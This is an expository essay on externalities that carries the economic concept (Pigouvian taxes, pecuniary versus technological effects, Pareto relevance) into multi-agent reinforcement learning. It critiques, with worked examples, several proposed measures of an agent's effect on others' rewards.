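# Externalities in multi-agent systems: defining an agent's effect on social welfare beyond its own reward

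## Externalities in economics and the multi-agent setting

An externality is a cost or benefit that one party's activity creates for another and that is not reflected in any payment between them. Factory smoke is a standard example. The neighbours pay for extra washing and lighting, but the factory's owner does not bear those costs through the price of its goods. Economists have used the idea for about a century, mostly to explain why people who each pursue their own gain can end up with less in total than they could have had.

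Researchers have borrowed the idea of externalities for multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each program, or agent, learns to maximise its own numerical reward, called its local reward, and its actions can raise or lower the rewards of other agents. Correcting for these effects requires measuring them, and researchers have proposed several measures that do not agree with one another, although they draw on the same economics and share most of their notation.

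### What economists mean by the word

Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green, in the graduate textbook *Microeconomic Theory* (1995), find an externality wherever one agent's actions directly affect the well-being of a consumer or the production possibilities of a firm. In a passage that *A solution for external costs beyond negotiation and taxation* (2022) quotes from them, the consumer or firm is "directly affected by the actions of other agents in the economy". Most of the work in this definition falls to the word "directly". Everybody in an economy depends on everybody else, and as Lagueux, in *Learning from the debate on externalities*, points out, it would be absurd to see an externality in the baker's effect on the customer, since the customer pays for the bread. A direct effect is one that does not pass through the market. (Lecture notes by Squintani (2020), in *EC9D3 Advanced Microeconomics,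 Part I*, call the same thing an "indirect effect", meaning one that comes from another agent and does not travel through prices. The words are opposite and the content is the same.)

Economists have given the word "externality" incompatible meanings. Lagueux lists several: missing property rights, unpriced inputs, excessive transaction costs and several more. Lagueux also quotes Kenneth Arrow, who as late as 1970 could find no clear general definition in the literature. Lagueux explains the disagreement by arguing that "externality" is a residual concept. It covers whatever the market leaves out, so its extent depends on what an economist takes the market to be. Anyone who uses the word where there is no market therefore has to say what takes the market's place.

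In an older approach, Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920, compared what an extra unit of investment yields to the investor (its marginal private net product) with what it yields to society (its marginal social net product). The two differ when part of the yield goes initially to other people. In the case that later economists treated as typical, person A provides a paid service to person B and incidentally helps or harms third parties, and it is impractical to charge those who benefit or compensate those who are harmed. Self-interested investors move resources until the marginal private yields are equal across all uses. If the marginal social yields still differ, moving some resources would raise the total yield to society, but no investor has a reason to move them.

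The same gap appears on the cost side. In the lecture slides *Externalities part I*, Autor (2025) describes it as a difference between the private and social cost of the marginal unit (the last one produced or consumed), so the actor faces the wrong price.

### A factory and its neighbours

Suppose a factory earns a profit of 10q − q² from an output of q units, and each unit harms the neighbours by 4. Social welfare W, the sum of how well everyone does, is then 10q − q² − 4q.

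| Output q | Owner's profit | Harm to neighbours | Social welfare W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 21 | 12 | 9 |
| 4 | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| 5 | 25 | 20 | 5 |

An owner who considers only profit expands until producing a little more adds nothing to it. The slope of the profit curve is 10 − 2q, which reaches zero at q = 5. Welfare has the slope 10 − 2q − 4 and peaks at q = 3. When output rises from four units to five, the owner gains 1 and the neighbours lose 4. Closing the factory would not help either, because welfare is lower at zero output than at five units.

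If the government charges the owner 4 per unit, the owner's profit after tax is 10q − q² − 4q, which is the formula for W. The output that is best for the owner is then also best for everyone together, and the owner picks q = 3. Economists call such a charge a Pigouvian tax and say that it internalises the externality, meaning that the owner's calculation now includes the harm. The 12 that the owner pays in tax is a transfer and does not change the total, provided that whoever receives it counts. The owner has 9, the neighbours have −12 and the treasury has 12, so the total is still 9. Whether the treasury passes the money on to the neighbours is a question of fairness and does not affect the output.

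*Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) treats the general case. An upstream firm sells q units at price p, and its cost c(q) rises at an increasing rate. Each unit does a constant harm α to a downstream firm. Without a tax, the upstream firm increases production until the cost of one more unit equals the price, c′(q) = p. Welfare is highest where c′(q) + α = p. (The paper prints a minus sign before α by mistake, but its next sentence correctly has the firm producing less.) The two conditions coincide only if α is zero. With p = 10, c(q) = q² and α = 4, the firm produces 5 units without a tax, while welfare is highest at 3, as in the factory example.

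The right tax rate is easy to find in this example because the harm per unit is constant. If the harm is instead q², each further unit does more damage than the one before, and the best output is 2.5. The marginal harm, meaning the harm per unit from a small increase in output, is 5 at that point, and a flat tax of 5 per unit leads the owner to produce that amount. An official who measured the marginal harm at the untaxed output of 5 would find it to be 10, and a tax at that rate would shut the factory down. A flat tax therefore has to match the marginal harm at the best output, which nobody has observed when the tax is introduced. A charge equal to the whole harm, q², avoids this problem, but the official must then know the whole harm curve.

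In his chapter on these divergences, Pigou describes "bounties and taxes" as the state's most obvious tools, but he gives no formula of this sort. His partial example is the British petrol duty, which paid for the upkeep of roads that motor cars wore out. Ronald Coase objected in 1960 that the parties can sometimes reach the best outcome by bargaining, without a tax.

### Benefits as well as harms

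The factory's externality is negative, but externalities can also be positive, as many of Pigou's examples are. A lighthouse guides ships from which nobody can conveniently collect a toll, a lamp at a private door lights the street, and scientific research leads to discoveries that enrich people who never paid for it. If each unit of the factory's output instead benefited the neighbours by 4, the owner would still stop at five units, where welfare is 45. Welfare would be highest at seven units, where it is 49, and a subsidy of 4 per unit would lead the owner to produce that amount.

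An agent generally does too much of what harms others and too little of what helps them. *Applications of the Coase Theorem* (2020) derives this from whether agent 2's utility rises or falls as agent 1 does slightly more of some activity. Agent 1 chooses the level of the activity to suit itself. That level is above the socially best one if a slight increase would lower agent 2's utility, and below it if a slight increase would raise agent 2's utility.

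### Effects that run through prices

People also help and hurt each other by changing prices. In an example from *Notes on Externalities*, Smith bids $500 for a chair at an auction, topping Jones's bid of $450, so Jones must offer $501 to get it. If Jones does, Smith's bid has cost Jones $51 and brought the seller an extra $51. Economists call this a pecuniary externality. Technological externalities, such as smoke, change what people can produce or enjoy. Helbling (2017) calls them "technical" externalities in *Externalities*. The textbook definition includes only technological externalities.

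Economists took some time to make this separation. Lagueux traces it through a debate from the 1920s to the 1940s about industries whose growth raises the price of their inputs. The higher price is a real cost to each firm, but it is income to the suppliers, so the price rise itself uses up no resources. Pigou makes the same argument about new machinery. When a better process lowers the price of a product, the owners of old plant lose money. Pigou called it a fallacy to count this loss against the invention, as some writers wanted to, because buyers gain from the lower price exactly what the old producers lose.

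The gains and losses from a price change cancel only under certain conditions. An extra dollar must matter as much to the loser as to the winner. This can fail when people cannot borrow or insure themselves freely, and price changes can then reduce welfare as well as redistribute it. The sum must also include both sides of the trade. In a model with two bidding agents and no seller, Jones's $51 would appear as a loss with no offsetting gain.

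### Externalities with nothing to correct

A technological externality can exist without anything having gone wrong, as Buchanan and Stubblebine (1962) showed in *Externality*. They noted that rigorous definitions of the concept were hard to find, despite its central place in welfare economics, and supplied several. The most important one here is that an externality is Pareto-relevant if some change in the activity, along with any compensation, would make the affected party better off and leave the acting party no worse off.

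At five units, the factory's smoke passes this test. Cutting output to four would cost the owner 1 and save the neighbours 4, so any payment between 1 and 4 would leave both sides better off. At three units, the smoke fails the test because cutting output to two would cost the owner 5 and still save the neighbours only 4, so no payment could benefit both. The neighbours still suffer 12 worth of harm at three units, so the externality remains, but it no longer causes inefficiency.

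An externality can also leave the outcome efficient without any tax or bargain. Suppose the factory's smoke is negligible but the building spoils a view, which costs the neighbours 4 whether the factory makes one unit or five. The owner makes five units, welfare is 25 − 4 = 21, and no other output does better. The neighbours would pay at most 4 to have the factory gone, and the owner would want 25. Pigou's door lamp may well be a positive example. If the householder would light it anyway, passers-by get their light for free and there is no shortage of lamps to correct.

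The blog Knowledge Problem calls the article "the most important unknown paper on externality" and draws from it the lesson that only some externalities should concern policy. Another lesson is that the harm and the welfare shortfall, both reasonable things to want to know, need separate numbers. At five units the smoky factory does 20 worth of harm, and welfare is 4 below its best. At three units it still does 12 worth of harm, but the shortfall is zero.

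### From markets to Markov games

Most work on learning agents replaces the market with a Markov game, a model in which several agents act at each step, their actions together change a shared situation, and each receives its own reward. *LOPT* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2023), a paper on learning Pigouvian taxes, sets out the usual notation. The state s describes the situation at a given step. Each of the N agents, indexed by i, picks an action a_i, and these actions form the joint action **a**. The state and the joint action determine each agent's local reward r_i and the probabilities of the next state. An agent may see only part of the state, called its observation. Its policy is the rule, possibly random, that turns what it observes into an action, and learning means adjusting that policy.

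Two factories on one river make a small example. Each earns 10q − q² from its own output q and loses 4 for every unit that the other makes. Let each choose between three units and five. Their rewards at each step, with factory 1's first, are:

| | Factory 2 makes 3 | Factory 2 makes 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Factory 1 makes 3** | 9, 9 | 1, 13 |
| **Factory 1 makes 5** | 13, 1 | 5, 5 |

Nothing carries over from one step to the next here, so there is only one state. If part of each day's waste stayed in the river, the state would have to include how dirty the river was.

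Agents usually value future rewards as well as the present one. The discounted return adds up an agent's rewards over time, multiplying the reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 5 at every step forever is worth 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 50, and a reward of 9 at every step is worth 90.

The value Q of an action is the return that an agent can expect if it takes that action now and everybody follows their policies afterwards. Since the result depends on what the others do now as well, Hua and colleagues write it for the whole joint action:

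Q_i(s, **a**) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r_i(s^t, **a**^t) ], starting from state s and joint action **a**

Here E is the average over everything random, and s^t and **a**^t are the state and the joint action at step t. Suppose each factory's policy is to always make five units. Factory 1's value for making five now is 50. Its value for making three now and returning to five afterwards is only 1 + 0.9 × 50 = 46, so it has no reason to make fewer.

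Factory 2 has no reason to change its policy either, so the pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can raise its own return by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. Yet both factories would do better at three units. Hua and colleagues call this a social dilemma, a situation in which choices that are rational for each agent lead to a poor result for all. There can also be more than one equilibrium. If the state records whether anyone has ever made five units, both factories can adopt the policy of making three until that happens and five ever after. A factory that switches to five first then gets a return of 13 + 0.9 × 50 = 58, compared with 90 if it keeps making three, so this pair of policies is also a Nash equilibrium, and a much better one for both factories. Which equilibrium a group of learning agents reaches, if any, depends on how they learn.

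Social welfare in a Markov game is usually the sum of all the agents' rewards, discounted in the same way. This sum ignores how rewards are distributed, so rewards of 13 and 1 count the same as rewards of 7 and 7. Squintani's notes give each person's utility a weight and obtain different efficient outcomes from different weights. The plain sum sets every weight to one. Adding rewards also requires a common unit. In *The Economics of Welfare* the unit is money, and the value of a social net product is a money measure of satisfaction. The rewards of artificial agents are numbers chosen by a designer, and adding them makes sense only if the designer meant a point for one agent to be worth a point for another.

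If we accept the sum, we can compare each factory's value with their combined value. When each factory makes five units at every step, their combined return is 100. If factory 1 makes three units at just one step, the combined reward at that step is 14 instead of 10, and the combined return rises to 104, but factory 1's own return falls from 50 to 46.

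## What it means for a reward to leave an effect out

When factory 1 cut its output to three units for one step, factory 2 gained 8, but factory 1's reward included none of that gain. Hua and colleagues call such effects externalities. They adapt the economic definition by replacing market transactions with rewards, so an externality occurs when a learning agent's actions affect others in ways "not reflected in individual local rewards".

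They justify the change by an analogy in which an agent's action corresponds to market behaviour, its local reward corresponds to a firm's payoff, and the externalities are the "unintended effects" on others. The analogy also depends on the unstated premise that, because the game has no prices, the rewards must take the market's place in the original definition.

### Testing the analogy

Most actions in a Markov game, unlike market transactions, do not require another party's consent. In Cleanup, one of the games on which Hua and colleagues test their method, agents earn a point for each apple they pick, and apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in the water. An agent can move around, pick apples or fire a beam that removes waste without any other agent's agreement. These actions are more like the factory's smoke than its sales. The definition still applies, because it only requires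 that actions have effects.

A firm's profit is both what the firm pursues and what it gets, but an artificial agent's reward is less closely tied to its payoff. The agent learns to pursue whatever reward the designer chose, which may have little to do with how well the agent, or the person it works for, is doing. If a designer gives a delivery robot a bonus for exploring new streets, its reward can rise on a detour that helps nobody. An agent's reward can also include somebody else's payoff, and then it matters a good deal whether social welfare counts the agent's reward or its own payoff.

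The absence of prices causes the most trouble. *On the definition of externality as a missing market* (Berta, 2017) traces the concept through general equilibrium theory, which models an economy as a complete set of markets where everyone takes prices as given. Economists who use this model often define an externality as one agent's decision entering another agent's utility function. Heller and Starrett argued in 1976 that this is not a very useful definition without specifying the institutions. Under barter, what one trader consumes depends directly on what the other will give up, so every exchange would be an externality by this definition. Berta replies that barter is itself a kind of market, and that a trader can refuse an exchange, unlike a neighbour exposed to smoke.

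As in barter, each agent's reward in a Markov game depends on everyone's actions. Hua and colleagues' condition about rewards narrows the concept somewhat, but it still includes effects of trade that economists exclude. Under the definition as worded, the baker's sale to a paying customer has a positive externality, though economists would not count it as one. If a loaf costs 2 to make, sells for 3 and is worth 5 to the customer, welfare rises by 3 and the baker's profit by 1. The other 2 is the customer's gain, which is not part of the baker's reward. Cleanup has no trade, so the problem does not arise there, but it would in any game where agents can make and decline offers.

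Some economists have restricted externalities to unintended effects. According to Berta, Ezra Mishan wanted the term to cover only incidental by-products of otherwise legitimate activity, so that gradually poisoning one's mother-in-law would not count. Baumol and Oates likewise excluded a driver who deliberately splashes mud on a pedestrian he dislikes. Berta points out that the mathematics does not capture this distinction, because a utility function that depends on another person's action looks the same whether the action was careless or malicious. Hua and colleagues' formulas also have no term for intention, so the word "unintended" could be dropped from their definition without loss.

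### Whose reward leaves the effect out?

Suppose a factory's waste kills fish in a lake, and the factory's reward doesn't include this harm. If the model contains an angler who earns a reward for each fish caught, the harm lowers the angler's reward. If nobody in the model fishes, the harm is missing from every reward. The phrase "individual local rewards" fits both cases.

Hua and colleagues mostly mean cases like the angler's. Their introduction describes effects on others that do not appear in the agent's own reward. Their formulas, however, begin with the other case, in which an effect is missing from every agent's reward. In their market model, social welfare is the sum of the firms' profits plus a term x_i for each firm, which represents effects the market does not record, such as pollution or job creation. In the Markov game, they redefine x_i as agent i's influence on the other agents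 and add it to the rewards. They then drop it, because each agent's behaviour already affects the others' rewards.

Dropping the term x_i from the welfare sum is correct as long as every effect falls on some agent with a reward. When the two factories on the river make three units each, each earns 9, which is 21 of profit less 12 of harm from the other factory. Adding an x_i of −12 for each factory would subtract the harm a second time and change the total from 18 to −6. The term belongs in the sum only for effects that no reward includes.

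*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) models two parties, an agent and a principal. The agent chooses all the actions, and each action determines both parties' rewards and the probabilities of the next state. The agent's pollution lowers the principal's reward but not the agent's own. Before each action, the principal can offer the agent payments that depend on what the agent does. A payment is added to the agent's reward and subtracted from the principal's, so it cancels in the sum of the two, which is Helou's measure of welfare.

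In *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2024), an externality arises when an agent "does not pay an appropriate cost" for an action that benefits the agent and harms others, "in particular those that are not a party to the decision-making process". This definition covers the dead fish whether or not the model contains an angler. It leaves out benefits to others, such as those from cleaning the water in Cleanup. The definition also implies that an agent that pays the appropriate cost causes no externality, however much harm it does. The factory that made three units under a tax of 4 per unit did 12 worth of harm to its neighbours, but it caused no externality because it paid 12 in tax. After giving this definition, the paper mostly uses the term "social harm" instead.

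The part about who is a party to the decision fits a Markov game poorly, because each agent picks its own action and no other agent is ever a party to that choice. The phrase makes more sense for the mechanisms that Ng and colleagues go on to study, in which agents report how much they value each outcome and a rule then picks an outcome.

### The uncaptured effect

One quantity covers the fish in both cases. Let Δ stand for the change that an agent's action makes, compared with some other action that it could have taken. The uncaptured effect of agent i's action is then

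uncaptured effect = ΔW − Δr_i

that is, the change in social welfare minus the change in the agent's own reward. If W is the sum of all the rewards, taking away r_i leaves the rewards of everybody else:

ΔW − Δr_i = Σ_{j≠i} Δr_j

The uncaptured effect then equals the external effect, which is the change in the other agents' rewards. In the river example, suppose factory 2 makes three units and factory 1 goes from three to five. Welfare falls from 18 to 14, and factory 1's reward rises from 9 to 13. The uncaptured effect is −4 − 4 = −8, which is exactly what factory 2 loses. If W also included the fish that nobody in the model catches, the harm to them would be in ΔW but not in Δr_i, so it would also be part of the uncaptured effect.

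An agent can still choose the action that is best for welfare when its reward leaves an effect uncaptured. In a setting like Helou's, suppose that clean production gives the agent 0.6 and the principal 0.8, while dirty production gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Switching from clean to dirty raises the agent's reward by 0.3 and lowers welfare by 0.4, so the uncaptured effect is −0.7. If the principal pays 0.7 for clean production, the agent gets 1.3 for clean and 0.9 for dirty. Switching now lowers the agent's reward by 0.4, as much as it lowers welfare, so the uncaptured effect is zero. With a payment of only 0.4, the agent would get 1.0 for clean and 0.9 for dirty, so it would still choose clean production, even though switching would have an uncaptured effect of −0.3. This is consistent with Helou's finding, in simulations, that even coarse incentives can correct inefficient behaviour.

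The subtraction also requires W and r_i to be in the same unit. Multiplying an agent's reward by ten does not change which policy is best for it, but if W stays the same, factory 1's gain from moving to five units becomes 40 and the uncaptured effect becomes −44. An agent whose reward is half of W will always prefer whatever is best for W, although half of every change in welfare is uncaptured. The size of the uncaptured effect is therefore meaningful only when the designer has put rewards and welfare on one scale, and even then it does not measure how badly the agent will behave.

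### Agents that care about each other

Suppose an action gives agent 1 a payoff of 2 and costs agent 2 a payoff of 3. Let W be the sum of the two payoffs, so that the action lowers it by 1. Agent 1's reward is its own payoff plus a weight w times agent 2's payoff, and its decision depends on w:

| Weight w | Change in agent 1's reward | Uncaptured effect | Does agent 1 act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.5 | −4.5 | yes |
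| 0 | 2 | −3 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | yes |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | no |

The harm to agent 2 is 3 in every row. With a weight of 0.5, agent 1 takes half of the harm into account, and the other half is the uncaptured effect. A yes-or-no definition of whether the reward reflects the effect doesn't fit this case, because the reward reflects it in part. Agent 1 acts whenever its own gain is above 1.5, but the action is good for the two agents together only if the gain is above 3. This weight therefore prevents some harmful actions but not this one.

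The spiteful agent, with a weight of −0.5, is a version of Baumol and Oates's driver. Its harm is deliberate, so they would not call it an externality. The uncaptured effect includes this harm and is larger than the harm itself, because the agent's reward counts agent 2's loss as a gain. Including it seems more useful for correcting the agent's incentives.

All of this depends on building W from payoffs rather than rewards. If agent 1 puts a weight of 0.5 on agent 2's payoff and agent 2 cares only about itself, adding up their rewards counts agent 2's payoff one and a half times. An action that raises agent 1's payoff by 4 and lowers agent 2's by 3 would then appear to reduce welfare, since the rewards sum to 4 − 1.5 − 3 = −0.5, although the two together are better off by 1. Summing rewards would also make the uncaptured effect of the action in the table −3, the same as if agent 1 had no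 altruism.

Economists have encountered this double counting when deciding whether public projects are worth their cost. Suppose two neighbours are considering a street lamp that would give each of them light worth 4 and cost each of them 5, so each would lose 1. If each also gives half weight to the other's light, each might value the lamp at 6, and it would seem worth building. But a neighbour who cares about the other's light should also give half weight to the other's bill, which subtracts another 2.5 and leaves each of them at −1.5. Bergstrom (2006) argues in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* that private valuations are the right ones to add up, provided that people's concern for others respects those others' own preferences. A neighbour who wanted the street lit for the other's safety, but did not mind what the other had to pay, would not meet this condition.

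Envy raises a related problem. If agent 2's reward falls by 0.5 whenever agent 1 eats an apple, then eating an apple has an external effect of −0.5 when W is the sum of rewards, and none when W is the sum of payoffs. Mishan, as Berta recounts, wanted to leave such feelings out because no government would make some people poorer to relieve other people's envy. The question is practical for learning agents because one of the methods that Hua and colleagues compare with their own gives agents an aversion to inequality so that they will cooperate. Welfare should then be calculated from the game's own rewards, without the added aversion, because otherwise a change in the training method would change the measure used to judge it.

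### An apple that somebody else would have eaten

Agent 1 takes an apple that agent 2 was about to eat. Agent 1's reward rises by 1 and agent 2's falls by 1, so welfare, the sum of their rewards, stays the same. The uncaptured effect is the change in welfare minus the change in agent 1's reward, 0 − 1 = −1, which equals agent 2's loss.

This cancellation resembles the one at the auction, where Jones's extra $51 went to the seller, except that no price is involved and the actor is the one who gains. Nothing needs correcting in this case. But suppose that walking to the apple reduces agent 1's reward by 0.3, and would reduce agent 2's by only 0.1 because agent 2 is nearer. If agent 1 gets there first, it gains 0.7 and agent 2 loses 0.9, so welfare falls by 0.2. A charge of 0.9, equal to agent 2's loss, would make agent 1 leave the apple alone. If agent 1 were the nearer one, it would gain 0.9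 and agent 2 would lose 0.7. After a charge of 0.7, agent 1 would still take the apple and keep 0.2, which equals the rise in welfare. The other agent's loss is therefore the right basis for a charge, even though it is much larger than any loss of welfare.

This affects how to read the Cleanup results. In a game with five agents, Hua and colleagues found that the two that only picked apples paid heavy taxes, and attributed this to negative externalities. But in this game waste slows the growth of apples, and picking them produces no waste. If an agent picks an apple instead of standing still, the others lose at most that apple, and total welfare does not fall. If it picks instead of cleaning the water, the others can lose much more. The taxes do not show which of these harms is involved, because the method sets each tax as a share of the agent's reward, and an agent that only cleans has no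 reward to tax.

### Influence on what others do

Researchers have also measured how strongly one agent affects another without asking who gains. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, pay agents for changing what other agents do. An agent's total reward is αe + βc, where e is what it earns in the game, c is its influence, and α and β are weights. For agent i, the influence is

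c_i = Σ_{j≠i} D_KL[ p(a_j | a_i, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j) ]

The first term in the brackets is the probability of each of agent j's possible actions, given what j observes (s_j) and what agent i has just done. Agent i obtains the second term by considering other actions it might have taken, working out how j would have responded to each, and averaging the responses, weighting each by how likely the action was. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first set of probabilities is from the second, and is zero when they are the same.

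In a run of Cleanup, one agent trained this way learned to move only when it was going after an apple. A nearby agent could tell from these movements that there was an apple outside its own view, and it changed its plans. Groups with influence rewards also collected more in total than groups of ordinary learning agents, both in Cleanup and in a second game, Harvest.

Influence went along with higher welfare in those games, but the formula doesn't guarantee this because it doesn't include any agent's reward. Suppose agent 1 goes left or right with equal probability and agent 2 always follows. Once agent 1 has moved, agent 2's probabilities are 1 and 0, but on average they are one half each, so c is ln 2, or about 0.69. It has this value whether agent 2 gains or loses five points by following. An agent can also affect another's reward when c is zero. In the river example, if factory 2 always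 makes five units, factory 1 has no influence on it, so c is zero. Yet factory 1 reduces factory 2's reward by 8 when it increases its own output from three units to five.

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence another "in a non-cooperative way". They argue that this problem disappears when the influence works through messages, because the listener learns from its own reward in the game and can ignore a message that does not help it. That is a fair argument about the listener, but other agents can still be harmed, since a message that leads the listener to an apple may leave a third agent without it.

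### The largest effect an agent could have

Pieroth, Fitch and Belzner (2024), in *Detecting Influence Structures in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, do use the other agent's reward. They take a state s and a joint action **a**, hold everybody's action fixed except agent i's, and see how far i could move agent j's expected return by choosing differently:

U_{i→j}(s, **a**) = max Q_j(s, **a**_−i, a_i) − min Q_j(s, **a**_−i, a_i)

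Both the maximum and the minimum run over all of agent i's possible actions a_i, and **a**_−i stands for the actions of the others. Q_j is agent j's value, except that it adds up how far j's rewards lie above or below their long-run average instead of discounting them. The state impact measurement (SIM) averages U over the joint actions that the agents' policies produce in one state. The total impact measurement (TIM) also averages over states, according to how often each occurs:

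SIM_{i→j}(s) = Σ_**a** π(s, **a**) U_{i→j}(s, **a**)

TIM_{i→j} = Σ_s d(s) SIM_{i→j}(s)

Here π(s, **a**) is the probability of the joint action **a** in state s, and d(s) is the long-run share of time the game spends in that state.

On the river, factory 1 can make three units or five, and its choice changes factory 2's reward by 8 whatever factory 2 does. There is only one state, so SIM and TIM are both 8. They stay at 8 even if factory 1 makes three units 99 times out of 100, although its external effect, compared with making three, is then zero 99 times and −8 once. If the extra output helped factory 2 instead of harming it, the external effect of making five would be +8, and both measurements would still be 8. If factory 1 could also cause a toxic spill that lowered factory 2's reward by 100, both would rise to 100, however rarely it caused one.

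Pieroth and colleagues designed their measurements to show who can affect whom, and tested them in a game in which three agents collect coins on a grid. An agent gets one point for any coin it picks up. When agent 1 takes a coin that belongs to agent 2 or agent 3, the owner loses two points. Agent 3 also loses two points when agent 2 takes one of agent 3's coins. There are no other penalties. The estimates matched this pattern, though they were made without using the rules of the game. Agent 1 had a large impact on everyone, agent 2 on itself and agent 3, and agent 3 mainly on itself. These large impacts don't by themselves show harm, because bonuses of the same size as the penalties could also have produced large impacts.

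If agent i's TIM on agent j is zero, no action of i, in any state, changes j's expected return while everyone's policies stay as they are, so i's external effect on j is zero whatever one compares its actions with. But an estimated TIM will seldom be exactly zero. It is a maximum minus a minimum, which cannot be negative, so errors in the estimated values make unconnected agents look connected. In tests on randomly generated games, Pieroth and colleagues found that the final errors were largest where the fewest agents depended on one another.

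## Externality as the shortfall from the best achievable welfare

Pieroth and colleagues measure what an agent could do to others, so their measurements stay the same whether the agent behaves well or badly. Hua and colleagues propose a measure that depends on the action an agent actually takes. They define an agent's externality as the difference between the welfare the group would reach under its best joint plan and the welfare it would reach if that agent departed from the plan.

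### The influence term

In Hua and colleagues' market model, x_i is the effect of firm i that is not recorded in any transaction, and the firm pays a tax proportional to x_i. The constant of proportionality must be negative, because x_i is negative for pollution and the tax should be positive. For the factory whose smoke affects its neighbours, x is −4q and the tax is 4q. At this stage, the tax is an ordinary Pigouvian tax.

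Hua and colleagues carry the term over to the Markov game by adding it to every agent's reward:

Q(s, **a**, **x**) = E[ Σ_t γ^t Σ_i ( r_i(s^t, **a**^t) + x_i(s^t, a_i^t) ) ]

Here **x** is the joint influence, the list of all the x_i. Hua and colleagues drop the term from their next formula because it counts effects twice.

Another problem with the term is that x_i depends only on the state and agent i's own action, while an agent's effect on others usually depends on what the others are doing. In Escape Room, a small game that Hua and colleagues use alongside Cleanup, an agent gets a reward of 10 for opening a door, but only if enough other agents are pulling a lever. Any other move gives the agent −1, and standing still gives 0. In the two-agent version, one agent at the lever is enough. Pulling the lever then raises the other agent's reward by 11, from −1 to 10, if that agent is heading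 for the door, but has no effect on it if that agent is standing still, so no single value of x_i covers both cases.

### Welfare lost when one agent departs

Without x_i, the definition of agent i's externality is

E_i(s, **a**∗_−i, a_i) = Q∗(s, **a**∗) − Q(s, **a**∗_−i, a_i)

The first term is the total discounted reward when all agents follow the best joint policy, whose actions in state s are **a**∗. In the second term, agent i takes action a_i instead, while the others still take their actions from that policy, **a**∗_−i.

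On the river, the best plan is for each factory to make three units, which gives a total of 18 at each step. If factory 1 makes five for one step, the total at that step is 14, so E_1 is 4. Factory 2 has lost 8, but factory 1 has gained 4, and the definition sets one against the other. If g is what the agent gains by departing and h is what the others lose, then

E_i = h − g

Hua and colleagues' verbal definition describes an effect on others that the agent's own reward does not reflect, which would be h (8 here). E_i does not match this definition, because the agent's own gain of 4 reduces E_i even though the agent's reward fully reflects that gain.

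E_i can also never be negative, because no joint action beats the best one, so it cannot represent a benefit. In the two-agent Escape Room, suppose the best plan sends agent 1 to the lever and agent 2 to the door, for a total of 9. If agent 1 pulls the lever, E_1 is zero, although agent 2 is 11 better off than if agent 1 had stood still. If agent 1 stands still, the total is −1 and E_1 is 10, so the missing help counts as a harm. Hua and colleagues refer to positive externalities throughout, and one of their proofs treats agents that create them as a separate case, but no agent can create one under this definition.

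Q∗ is the value if everybody behaves optimally from now on, but the second Q has no star, so the notation doesn't specify what the agents do after the present step. With γ = 0.9, the best plan on the river is worth 180. If both factories return to three units after factory 1's single step at five, the second term is 14 + 0.9 × 180 = 176 and E_1 is 4. If they instead return to a habit of making five, the second term is 14 + 0.9 × 100 = 104 and E_1 is 76. In that case E_1 would be 72 even if factory 1 made three units now, as the plan requires, so only the first reading isolates the effect of the action.

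Later in the paper, Hua and colleagues restate the formula using single-step rewards instead of long-run values. In the river example, this again gives 18 − 14 = 4, but in Cleanup the result can have the wrong sign. Suppose the best plan has agent 1 cleaning the water while agent 2 picks an apple, for a total reward of 1 at this step. If agent 1 picks an apple instead of cleaning, the total is 2, and the single-step formula gives 1 − 2 = −1. Agent 1's departure from the plan appears to help because the resulting loss of apples doesn't reduce anyone's reward until later.

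### A prisoner's dilemma

Hua and colleagues use E_i to change what each agent learns from. They set a correction F_i equal to E_i and define the new reward as

r̂_i = r_i + F_i

They call this reward shaping, a general term for adding something to an agent's reward to guide its learning. Some kinds of shaping are designed to leave the agents' best policies unchanged, but *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that a Pigouvian toll modifies the rewards to give the game a different equilibrium. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) gives the usual standard for success, that the tax makes the socially optimal strategy a Nash equilibrium.

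That standard is simplest to apply in the prisoner's dilemma, where two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If both defect, each gets 1. Each agent gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but mutual cooperation has the highest total, 6.

When one agent defects from mutual cooperation, it gains 2 and the other agent loses 3, so the total reward falls from 6 to 5. E_i is therefore 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. The table gives an agent's reward under several corrections.

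| Correction for defecting | Other cooperates: cooperate / defect | Other defects: cooperate / defect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 / 5 | 0 / 1 |
| Add E_i = 1 | 3 / 6 | 0 / 2 |
| Subtract E_i = 1 | 3 / 4 | 0 / 0 |
| Charge the other's loss, 3 | 3 / 2 | 0 / −2 |

The equation as printed adds E_i, which gives the defector a bonus for reducing welfare. Subtracting E_i penalizes the defector, but too little, since defecting still yields 4 and cooperating yields 3. Subtracting the other agent's loss from the defector's reward makes cooperation the better choice in both columns.

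Hua and colleagues do not report these numbers, which come from applying their printed equations to a common set of payoffs. They give their own prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs before and after the correction, and write that cooperation becomes the dominant strategy, the better choice whatever the other agent does. The printed equation cannot produce that result with any payoffs. In every prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation has the highest total, E_i is zero for a cooperator and at least zero for a lone defector, so adding it never makes defection against a cooperator less attractive. Subtracting E_i would produce the result with some payoffs. If a lone defector got 4 instead of 5, defecting against a cooperator would raise the defector's payoff by 1 and lower the other agent's by 3, so E_i would be 2. After subtracting E_i, an agent facing a cooperator would get 2 for defecting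 and 3 for cooperating, and an agent facing a defector would get −1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating.

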